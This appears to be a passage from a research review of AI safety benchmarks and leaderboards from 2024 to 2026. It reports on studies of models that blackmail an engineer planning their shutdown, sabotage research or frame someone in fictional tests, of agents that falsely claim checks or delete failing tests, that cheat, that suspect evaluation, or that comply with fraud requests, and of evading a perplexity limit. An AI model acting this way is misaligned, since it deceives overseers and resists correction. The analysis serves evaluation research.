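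The choice of models also affects the study's result for image classifiers. Among classifiers trained to resist attacks, robustness to a standard attack had a correlation of −42% with ImageNet accuracy. But most of the listed classifiers were versions of four network designs, each trained at many levels of protection. Stronger protection usually lowers accuracy, so we would expect a negative correlation among these classifiers. The correlation reflects this trade-off within each design more than the effect of building better designs.

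### Repetitions on newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the safetywashing study. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models, including commercial ones, on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. They then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly, and whether benchmarks in different groups ranked them differently.

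Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with scores on capability tests than with each other, both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. This supports the safetywashing study's main claim but partly conflicts with its finding that most bias tests had low correlations with capabilities. The two studies used different benchmarks, and bias tests correlate so weakly with each other that even a moderate correlation with capability can be stronger.

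Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly and fails to notice that the text doesn't give the answer. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

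Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were the main exception. Scores on these tests did not track capability, and models that did well on them tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model also refuses harmless requests.

Desai and colleagues also found that, in one group of benchmarks, the scoring method was a better predictor of which tests agreed than the property they were supposed to measure. A shared format may be another reason for some of the high correlations in the 2024 study, since TruthfulQA and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, like MMLU. It can't explain all of them, because MT-Bench uses written answers scored by a model and still had a correlation of 79%.

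*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four tests for AI agents on up to 22 models and found that small samples of models could give seriously misleading correlations. With seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was 2%. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

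One of the four tests, R-Judge, repeats the lesson about metrics. A model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction u of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2u / (1 + u).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models. The official score had a 76% correlation with MMLU. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognises, had only a 16% correlation with MMLU, though the correlation had been 85% for the first nine models.

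Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −44% between capability and safety. With 19 more models, the correlation was −16%, but it is unclear from the data whether the link really weakened. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 10% between safety and Chatbot Arena scores. The claim that safe behaviour gets worse as models improve therefore has much weaker support than the claim that many safety tests measure ability. In Wang and colleagues' results, models with similar exam scores differed in safety by developer, which suggests that developers' choices matter, though each developer contributed only a few models.

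General ability still looks much as it did in 2024. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for leading models, found that the first principal component captured 79.4% of the variance. Safety is harder to reduce to one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that describing the results required three factors. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer defined one factor, which had almost no correlation with how strictly a model refuses requests. Averaging the eight scores would hide these differences.

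Some researchers now use capabilities correlations to choose their tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 study's code and data to pick nine "safetywashing-proof" benchmarks, including MACHIAVELLI, the sycophancy test and three sets of jailbreaks. The three jailbreak tests ranked models so similarly that the researchers merged them into one score. The Center for AI Safety's own competition opened four months before the 2024 study appeared, and its published judging criteria did not include a benchmark's correlation with capability.

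## Which alignment results get produced and rewarded, 2024 to 2026

The safetywashing study found that safety benchmarks can mislead by measuring general ability. Benchmarks may also lead researchers to work on the problems that are easiest to score. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and only some of its problems suit benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, note that deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks already have public benchmarks. They contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check).

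Researchers would need the correct answers to score a test of latent knowledge, but the problem assumes that people don't have them. They can use a substitute, such as questions that experts can answer and the supervisors in the experiment cannot, but then they have to argue that the result would hold for questions that no expert can answer. Mathematical proofs and close studies of single incidents don't produce scores.

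### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses 210 new safety benchmarks from conference papers and preprints. It defines safety broadly, as preventing or reducing harm from AI, so the sample includes tests of bias, fairness and privacy. It sorts the benchmarks by how familiar and how well understood the risk is.

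| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | Toxic language, or a fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 |
| Expected but poorly understood | New jailbreaks that software searches for | 33 |
| Understood elsewhere but overlooked in safety testing | Worse performance on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Harmful behaviour that emerges when several models interact | 2 |

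The last figure is low partly by definition, because an unforeseen risk becomes a known one once somebody has found it and written test items for it. The two exceptions used open-ended methods, such as having language models write many new tests and looking for surprises in the results. Much of the search for new dangers also happens in audits and investigations that never become benchmarks, so the 170 benchmarks in the first row are weak evidence that researchers neglect unknown risks.

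Most of the benchmarks (79%) report the share of answers that pass or fail as their main or only result. On such a test, a chatbot that insults two users scores worse than one that gives a single user working instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. In addition, 68% test single exchanges, although people can lead a model into harmful answers over a long conversation, and 89% use fixed data.

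A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues took the share of harmful requests that Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered on one benchmark. For each topic, they multiplied that share by how common such requests were in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Topic | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Requests per 100,000 | Estimated answers per 100,000 |
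|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 790 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5,930 | 1,150 |

The failure rates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of nine, but the estimated numbers of answers differ by a factor of about 1,000. (Yu and colleagues mix up the results for violence and sexual content in their main text but report them correctly in their appendix.) The method assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests, which are probably more extreme. It also counts answers without weighing how much harm each does, though one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than a thousand explicit stories.

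To account for severity, Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the study assumed that 59% of teenagers' use went to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. This measure is more useful to health regulators deciding where to act first than to researchers comparing models, because a leaderboard based on it would rank a popular model far below an unpopular one that behaves just as well.

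The percentages in the review are approximate. Yu and colleagues analysed benchmarks until new batches stopped revealing new practices, at about 160, and then continued to 210. This is a good way to find which practices exist but a weaker way to estimate how common each one is, and they describe the counts as indicative. Their search also required the word "benchmark", so the review cannot measure how much safety research takes other forms.

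### Five benchmark developers

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. The interviewees thought that benchmarks should guide progress, allow comparisons between models and hold developers to account, but they often did not know whether anyone used theirs. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference but could not tell whether other developers had adopted it.

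The industry participants based their own safety decisions on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and on user logs and feedback, rather than on published benchmarks. These methods change as the product and its users change. But companies rarely publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether these methods work better than published benchmarks.

Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that developers would train on any question he made public, and gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four had not updated theirs and had no plans to. One had intended to, but lost the incentive when he heard nothing about whether people were using his benchmark. Another needed new data that was hard to get.

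They also disagreed about what a good label is. A developer of a mental health benchmark held repeated training sessions because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Another participant wanted benchmarks to record such disagreement, since a stereotype in one country may mean nothing in another. The first approach gives a cleaner score but can hide that the score reflects one group's view.

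Five interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. If half of all developers updated their benchmarks, a random sample of five would still have a 19% chance of including at most one who did. Li and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks and social media, so their sample was not random. They acknowledge these limits. Their larger proposal, that safety benchmarks should draw continuous feedback from deployed products, is reasonable but needs better evidence.

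### Training against the blackmail test

Developers also use safety tests to guide training, and a model may then learn to pass the test without becoming safer in general. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe benchmark scores and training rewards as related proxies that can both improve while the underlying property remains uncertain. They caution that observing such a gap is not enough to identify its cause. That takes an experiment, and Anthropic has run the best one in alignment so far.

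In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes acted in seriously unethical ways in fictional scenarios. In one, a model reads company emails and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. Their main score was the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

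They first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on examples in which an AI declined to do wrong. For a second version, they added instructions that made the AI discuss its values while declining, then deleted the instructions before training. A third dataset consisted of ordinary chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. In these chats, the AI had no goal of its own to protect and no tools to misuse. Dataset sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

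| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI declines and explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows are equally good by test score. Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated audit, for which they had not trained the models. Training on scenarios similar to the tests had nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests but had not reduced misalignment in the audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour.

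This is the clearest direct evidence of overfitting in alignment training, because the models started from the same point and differed in their extra data. It resembles the HANS result, where training on similar sentences did not always teach the general rule. Contamination is unlikely to explain it, since Anthropic pretrained Sonnet 4 before publishing the blackmail scenarios.

The case for the advice data is good but not conclusive. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, so the best score, about 1%, may be partly luck. The audit is a better check, though Anthropic built it and ran it on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice data works because it teaches reasons as well as actions. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour on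 the tests was 19%. But the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

In a further experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though this data did not resemble the test. Few of the stories, if any, can have taught the model what to do about an engineer's affair, because Kutasov and colleagues did not aim them at blackmail or similar traps.

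They conclude that training directly on a test makes sense for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak, because fixing the tested behaviour fixes most of the problem. Blackmail in a fictional office matters mainly as a sign of how a model might behave elsewhere, and training on similar cases can stop the blackmail without fixing the behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic used such scenarios to train two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because released models differ in many ways.

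Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment suggests that how well the training generalizes depends on the training data. A low rate of misbehaviour is also harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

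### Hill-climbing that carried over

Chen and colleagues provide contrary evidence. They had AI agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, work on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the scores on several safety benchmarks to decide what to try next. It also had to preserve most of the model's general ability, so it could not succeed by making the model refuse everything.

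They measured success by the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 60 to 90 on a 100-point test has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents' best methods.

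This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' result, but the two studies set different tasks. Chen's agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one, whereas Kutasov's team trained on close imitations of a single kind of scenario. The type of failure may also matter, since sycophancy in a test looks much like sycophancy in use, while a blackmail test represents a wider set of dangers. Nobody has compared these explanations directly.

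According to Anthropic's summary of the study, audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Developers usually train a model for many purposes, so later training could undo the gains. The study still shows that hill-climbing on safety benchmarks can produce improvements beyond those benchmarks, but researchers need to check whether it has.

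### What benchmarks changed in interpretability

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, provides the strongest evidence that benchmarks can help safety research. For several years its most popular tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). As a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a much larger collection. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one idea, such as dogs or dishonesty.

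In a common version, training an SAE minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths),

where x is the original list, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and λ sets how strongly to discourage the use of many features. Researchers often judged new designs by the same two quantities, accurate reconstruction and few active features. Both are easy to compute. But an SAE can do well on both while spreading one idea over a dozen features, which makes it much less useful to a person trying to understand the model.

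SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues introduced in 2025, added measures of how well SAEs do the tasks people wanted them for, such as separating one concept from another or removing particular knowledge from a model. It covered more than 200 SAEs of eight types. Gains on the old measures did not reliably lead to gains on the new ones. The Matryoshka SAE was slightly worse on the old measures but much better at separating concepts, so researchers who looked only at the old measures would have overlooked it.

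AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published the same year, compared SAEs with other kinds of method on two tasks. The first was to detect whether a text involves a given concept. Among the best methods was a very simple one, the difference in means:

w = average of x over texts with the concept − average of x over texts without it.

Suppose the model's internal list has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for texts about dogs and (1, 1) for other texts. Then w is (2, 0), so only the first number matters. Multiplying each number in a list by the matching number in w and adding the results gives dog texts an average score of 6 and other texts an average of 2. A new text with the list (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, so it is probably about dogs. This method needs a few labelled examples and no second network.

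The second task was steering, which means making a model bring a concept into its answers. A judging model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. AxBench combined the scores with a harmonic mean, so an answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 got 1.2, and an answer with a 0 on any of them got 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method that changed the model's internal numbers. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

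The comparison has limits. The difference in means needs examples of a known concept, while an SAE might reveal one that nobody was looking for. Prompting also doesn't show how a model works. The benchmark's makers did well on both tasks with their own new method, which calls for caution because they also chose the test. Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov reported that a better way of selecting features made SAEs two to three times as good at steering. Their response to the poor score was useful because it identified a specific fault in how people had been using SAEs.

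Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion through its own experiments, reporting in March 2025 that SAEs did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team said it would give SAE research lower priority. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, described a wider move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. Practical tests evidently influenced what the team worked on, although public benchmarks were only part of its evidence.

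Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work, but Lindsey gives reasons other than benchmarks. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and their misbehaviour in real systems has created work for investigators. The team now favours research likely to help safety within about 18 months.

Interpretability benchmarks compared methods on the same underlying models, so researchers could not raise a score by building a more capable model, as they could on the tests in the safetywashing study. The benchmarks also included simple baselines that no researcher had a strong reason to promote, and that metric learning and recommender research had often failed to test properly. They were useful because they compared methods fairly, and there is little sign that this required public competition for first place. If researchers start to compete for the top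 AxBench score, they may tune their methods to score well with its judging model, and the benchmark would then need the same kind of separate check as the blackmail tests.

### Whether other kinds of work go unrewarded

Some critics argue that the field rewards theory, negative results and case studies too little because none of them produces a new best score. No published figures appear to settle this. Testing the claim would require data on acceptance rates, prizes or grants for alignment research, broken down by type of work and compared with the number and quality of attempts.

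SafeBench gave prizes only for safety benchmarks, and NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. ICML has a track for position papers, which argue for a view and need no score. These examples show that both kinds of work have outlets, but not which is easier to publish or fund.

Case studies have had considerable influence without a leaderboard. The blackmail scenarios began as a case study. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" that would make the risk vivid to people who had never considered it. The study also led Anthropic to investigate and change its safety training. Influence is a kind of reward, but this work came from a leading laboratory that already had an audience, and an equally good case study by a graduate student might not have the same influence.

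The DeepMind team's negative result on SAEs is a comparable example. It attracted attention and helped to justify a change of plan, but the team published it as a progress update on its own initiative, so it is weak evidence of how conference reviewers treat negative findings. There is even less evidence about theory. Chen and colleagues distinguish failures with benchmarks from tasks that are hard to supervise. This distinction explains why theoretical progress is difficult to score, which could make it harder to reward, but they did not study rewards.

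Even benchmark developers may get little reward for maintaining their benchmarks, which is some of their most useful work. Four of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed had stopped working on their benchmarks at publication, citing weak incentives or the cost of updating. If this is common, rewards depend partly on whether work is new, and benchmark maintenance would be under-rewarded along with careful proofs.

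If AI agents can improve benchmark scores in half-hour training runs, papers reporting such improvements will become easy to produce and may crowd out others. But they may also become less impressive, which would give researchers more time and more reason to work on problems that agents cannot yet score. ICLR publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so somebody could classify several years of alignment submissions by type and compare how they fared. That would still miss work that researchers never began because they expected it to be rejected.

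## Public rankings of model safety, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched HELM Safety, a leaderboard that ranks language models by safety. It runs five existing tests on each model and averages the results. Four of them, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest, include harmful requests that a model should refuse. The fifth, BBQ, is a test of social bias, and companies often publish their results on it when they release a new model.

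By June 2026 the leaderboard covered 81 models, and most of the refusal tests no longer separated them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates between 92% and 94% on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, so these tests add nearly the same amount to almost every model's average. HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, is the only refusal test that still separates the models. If the five tests count equally, ten extra points on HarmBench add only two to the average.

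HELM also uses HarmBench differently from its makers, who built it to test resistance to jailbreaks. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from a Stanford group that studies AI measurement, explains that the original test applies 16 attack methods to each request, while HELM uses the requests as written. A good HELM result therefore shows that a model refuses plain requests, but not how it responds to attacks. AIMS lists the test as saturated, which is hard to reconcile with a pass rate of 67%. But Stewart and colleagues used a strict rule, counting an answer as a pass only if two judging models both gave it full marks.

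### Whether HarmBench measures one attribute

People naturally read a HarmBench score as a measure of one attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues tested this reading in two ways with methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes.

HarmBench has about 200 direct requests for something harmful, about 100 that come with a longer piece of context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. If one attribute explained all the results, a single number per model should predict which requests it refuses. The standard formula is

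P(model passes item) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models. It resembles the formula behind Chatbot Arena's scores, with a test item in place of the second chatbot. Stewart and colleagues fitted several versions to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. They measured the errors by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. The last column of the table converts log-loss into the probability that each version typically gave to what actually happened.

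| Numbers describing each model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.470 | 62.5% |
| One, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Three (direct, contextual and copyright requests) | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven (by kind of harm) | 0.255 | 77.5% |

Three numbers predicted clearly better than one, but seven were hardly better than three. The copyright items differed most from the others. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, so a model that memorised few lyrics can pass without refusing anything.

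The second test compared models from different developers. If HarmBench measured only one attribute, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given item. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic ones and found 13 items on which matched models differed by more than chance would explain. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such item remained.

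For example, suppose model A passes 90% of the ordinary harmful requests in HarmBench and 50% of the copyright ones, while model B passes 75% and 95%. Both pass about 80% overall. On any copyright item, B will seem oddly strong for a model with that score, but not when compared with models that do equally well on copyright. The single score is also dangerous in practice because it hides the fact that B answers one in four of the ordinary harmful requests, while A answers one in ten.

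The first test is more convincing than the second, because models from one developer are not independent, eleven is a small group, and matching models on a narrower set of items can hide real differences between developers. But even in the first test, without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests lowered log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome from about 74.6% to 75.7%. The two tendencies also had a correlation of 0.785. A single score for the remaining 300 requests would therefore be a fairly good summary, even if it does not strictly measure one thing.

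*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) gives some support to using a single score. It tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to scheming, and found that a general alignment factor, which it compares to general intelligence in people, explained a substantial part of the differences between models. Such a factor is compatible with reporting separate scores, just as schools report marks in mathematics and French separately even though they tend to rise together. The sample of 24 models is also small for an analysis of 37 behaviours.

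Readers of HELM Safety should therefore look at the five results separately, and at HarmBench without its copyright items. A developer could raise the average of the five by filtering song lyrics and book passages out of its model's answers. A model that went from passing half of the copyright items to passing all of them would gain 12.5 points on HarmBench and 2.5 on the average, even if it responded no differently to someone who wants to make a weapon.

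### The Arena Alignment Index

Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, introduced its Alignment Index in October 2026. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which real users gave an agent work to do. Arena describes it as a measure of how closely models follow human intent. The company names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reports that newer generations do better than older ones. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made.

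With real sessions, unlike a fixed test, developers cannot download the questions in advance, and a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. But serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions for the research group Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one that it could not convert.

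When misbehaviour rates are around 2%, small differences between models are hard to detect. If Arena's 90,000 sessions were evenly divided, each model would have about 3,300, and a rate of 2% would have a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. A model with a rate of 2.5% misbehaves a quarter more often than one with a rate of 2.0%, but the gap between them would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The sample is large enough to separate good models from bad ones, but may be too small to rank the best.

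An agent can also move up the ranking by misbehaving less visibly, for example by making its false reports more plausible. A false claim to have checked something counts against it only if the user or a grader notices. Acting in line with the user's intent also doesn't make an agent safe, because the user may want help committing fraud.

Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 are both near the top of Arena's index, but in the cheating test from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs and Opus 5.5 in 4%. The results probably differ because Gray Swan designs its scenarios to offer a tempting shortcut, while most users' tasks offer none. Gray Swan's figure would be more useful to a buyer who plans to leave an agent unsupervised on difficult work, while one who wants help with routine tasks might reasonably prefer Arena's.

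### Refusals and harmless requests

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a safety index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. Counting the harmless requests is meant to keep a model that refuses everything from ranking first.

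If the index were a plain weighted average, with 70% of the weight on refusing harmful requests and 30% on answering harmless ones, a model that refused everything would score 70 and one that answered everything would score 30. A model that refused 90% of the harmful requests and answered 95% of the harmless ones would score 91.5. A developer could still raise that score by making the model excessively cautious. If it refused two more in every hundred harmful requests and four more in every hundred harmless ones, its score would rise by 0.2 points.

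The requests come from five tests, four of them public. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes the scoring easier to defend, but the harms it covers are also the ones developers have worked on longest. HELM's three saturated tests suggest that plain requests of this kind may soon stop separating the leading models. The ranking would then depend on the adversarial and harmless requests.

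A developer could score well by training a model to recognise the wording of the public tests and common attack techniques, but a new technique might still work. The scores also depend partly on whether a model is tested with a separate filter. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services, which may include such filters, and tests open-weight models on its own machines without any. It leaves them out to imitate a determined attacker, who can download an open model and run it without a filter. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it would underestimate the safety of an open model that a company runs behind its own filter.

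Artificial Analysis developed the index's accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from about two dozen other organisations. It says these partners, some of which make language models themselves, identified the harms of most concern. Their influence is a reason to ask how the index will treat the harder subjects it has postponed, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

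### Fifteen agents and 735 requests

Two days later Arena published a ranking based directly on how agents handle harmful requests. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Arena searched 180,000 real conversations for requests that an agent should refuse and kept 735, involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy. It gave each of 15 open-weight models every request five times, in an isolated environment without internet access. Other language models then judged whether the agent had actually helped.

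On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate, at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even if a model's five runs on each request always agreed, leaving only 735 independent results, the standard errors of the two lowest rates would be about 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points.

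The share of requests that a model complied with at least once in five runs was higher, at 28.8% on average and 68.3% for M3.1 Flash. The increase comes from counting five chances instead of one. 凤凰网 interprets it as a sign that repeated asking wears down a model's defences, but nobody pressed the models after a refusal. If M3.1 Flash had decided at random, with a 44.2% chance of complying each time, it would have complied at least once with 95% of the requests. The actual 68.3% is much lower, so the model was fairly consistent about which requests it would accept.

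A refusal in words is not enough for an agent, because in 29.5% of cases the model had already taken some action before it refused. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing. Together with the overall compliance rate, these figures imply that about half of all runs began with a tool. Models already inclined to help may be more likely to start with a tool, so requiring agents to write something first might change little.

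This ranking includes no harmless requests, so an agent that refused all work would come first. An incompetent agent would also rank well, because the judges looked at whether the agent had helped, and a failed attempt to write a phishing program provides little help. The biosecurity part of WMDP has the same fault. Reporting each agent's success rate on similar legitimate tasks beside its compliance rate would expose both kinds of agent.

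The judging models may also introduce error. In a separate study of AI judging in general, Arena found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The bias may be smaller here, because deciding whether an agent completed a fraud is less subjective than choosing the better of two answers, but confirming this would require a comparison with human graders.

Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test closed commercial models in the same way. Some of those models come from laboratories that pay Arena for evaluations, so whether it publishes their results on the same terms will be a useful test of its independence.

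### Perplexity as a limit

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different use for a score. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to let a model pass each limit only after its developer had shown adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their suggested yardstick came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, the measure of text prediction on which Melis and colleagues compared older language models. For a text of N words it is

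perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

Perplexity can be measured without exam questions or graders. It usually falls smoothly as developers pretrain larger models on more text, so it does not saturate as abruptly as an exam score. However, it measures capability and does not directly measure safety. Under the proposal, a model's perplexity determines when its developer has to supply separate evidence of safety.

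Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

Under a limit, a developer wants a capable model to look weak, the reverse of its incentive on a leaderboard. This can be trivial to do when the measure is perplexity. Suppose a developer mixes the model's predictions with 10% random noise spread over the whole vocabulary. A correct word that had a probability of 0.50 now has about 0.45, and the perplexity rises from 2 to about 2.2. The model's first choice of word doesn't change, so it can do everything it could before. Inspectors with access to the weights could detect such a crude trick.

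Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with because it is a normal part of development. It rewards a model for completing tasks, such as repairing a program, and not for predicting ordinary text. A laboratory at its perplexity limit could stop improving pretraining and use its computing power for reinforcement learning, which would make its model more capable without crossing the limit. That could also make the model less safe, since training that rewards results can reward cheating. Kaplan's objection is a strong argument against using perplexity alone. A limit that combined perplexity with tests of what agents can do would be harder to evade, but it would bring back the problems of agent benchmarks.

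### The case for ranking safety

Safety rankings give buyers information they would struggle to collect themselves. A company choosing an open-weight agent can see that one agent complied with dangerous requests about twelve times as often as another, a difference too large for any plausible flaw in the method to erase. Before such rankings, the company would have had to rely on each developer's own tests, which often use different questions and scoring rules.

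Comparison may also pressure developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that a developer's own results can show that a model has improved but not whether it is secure by a common standard. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built software that recombines them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and it estimates what an attacker using the software would have to spend. This cost estimate means more to a buyer than an average of five tests, but a developer could raise it by blocking only the parts in FAR.AI's collection.

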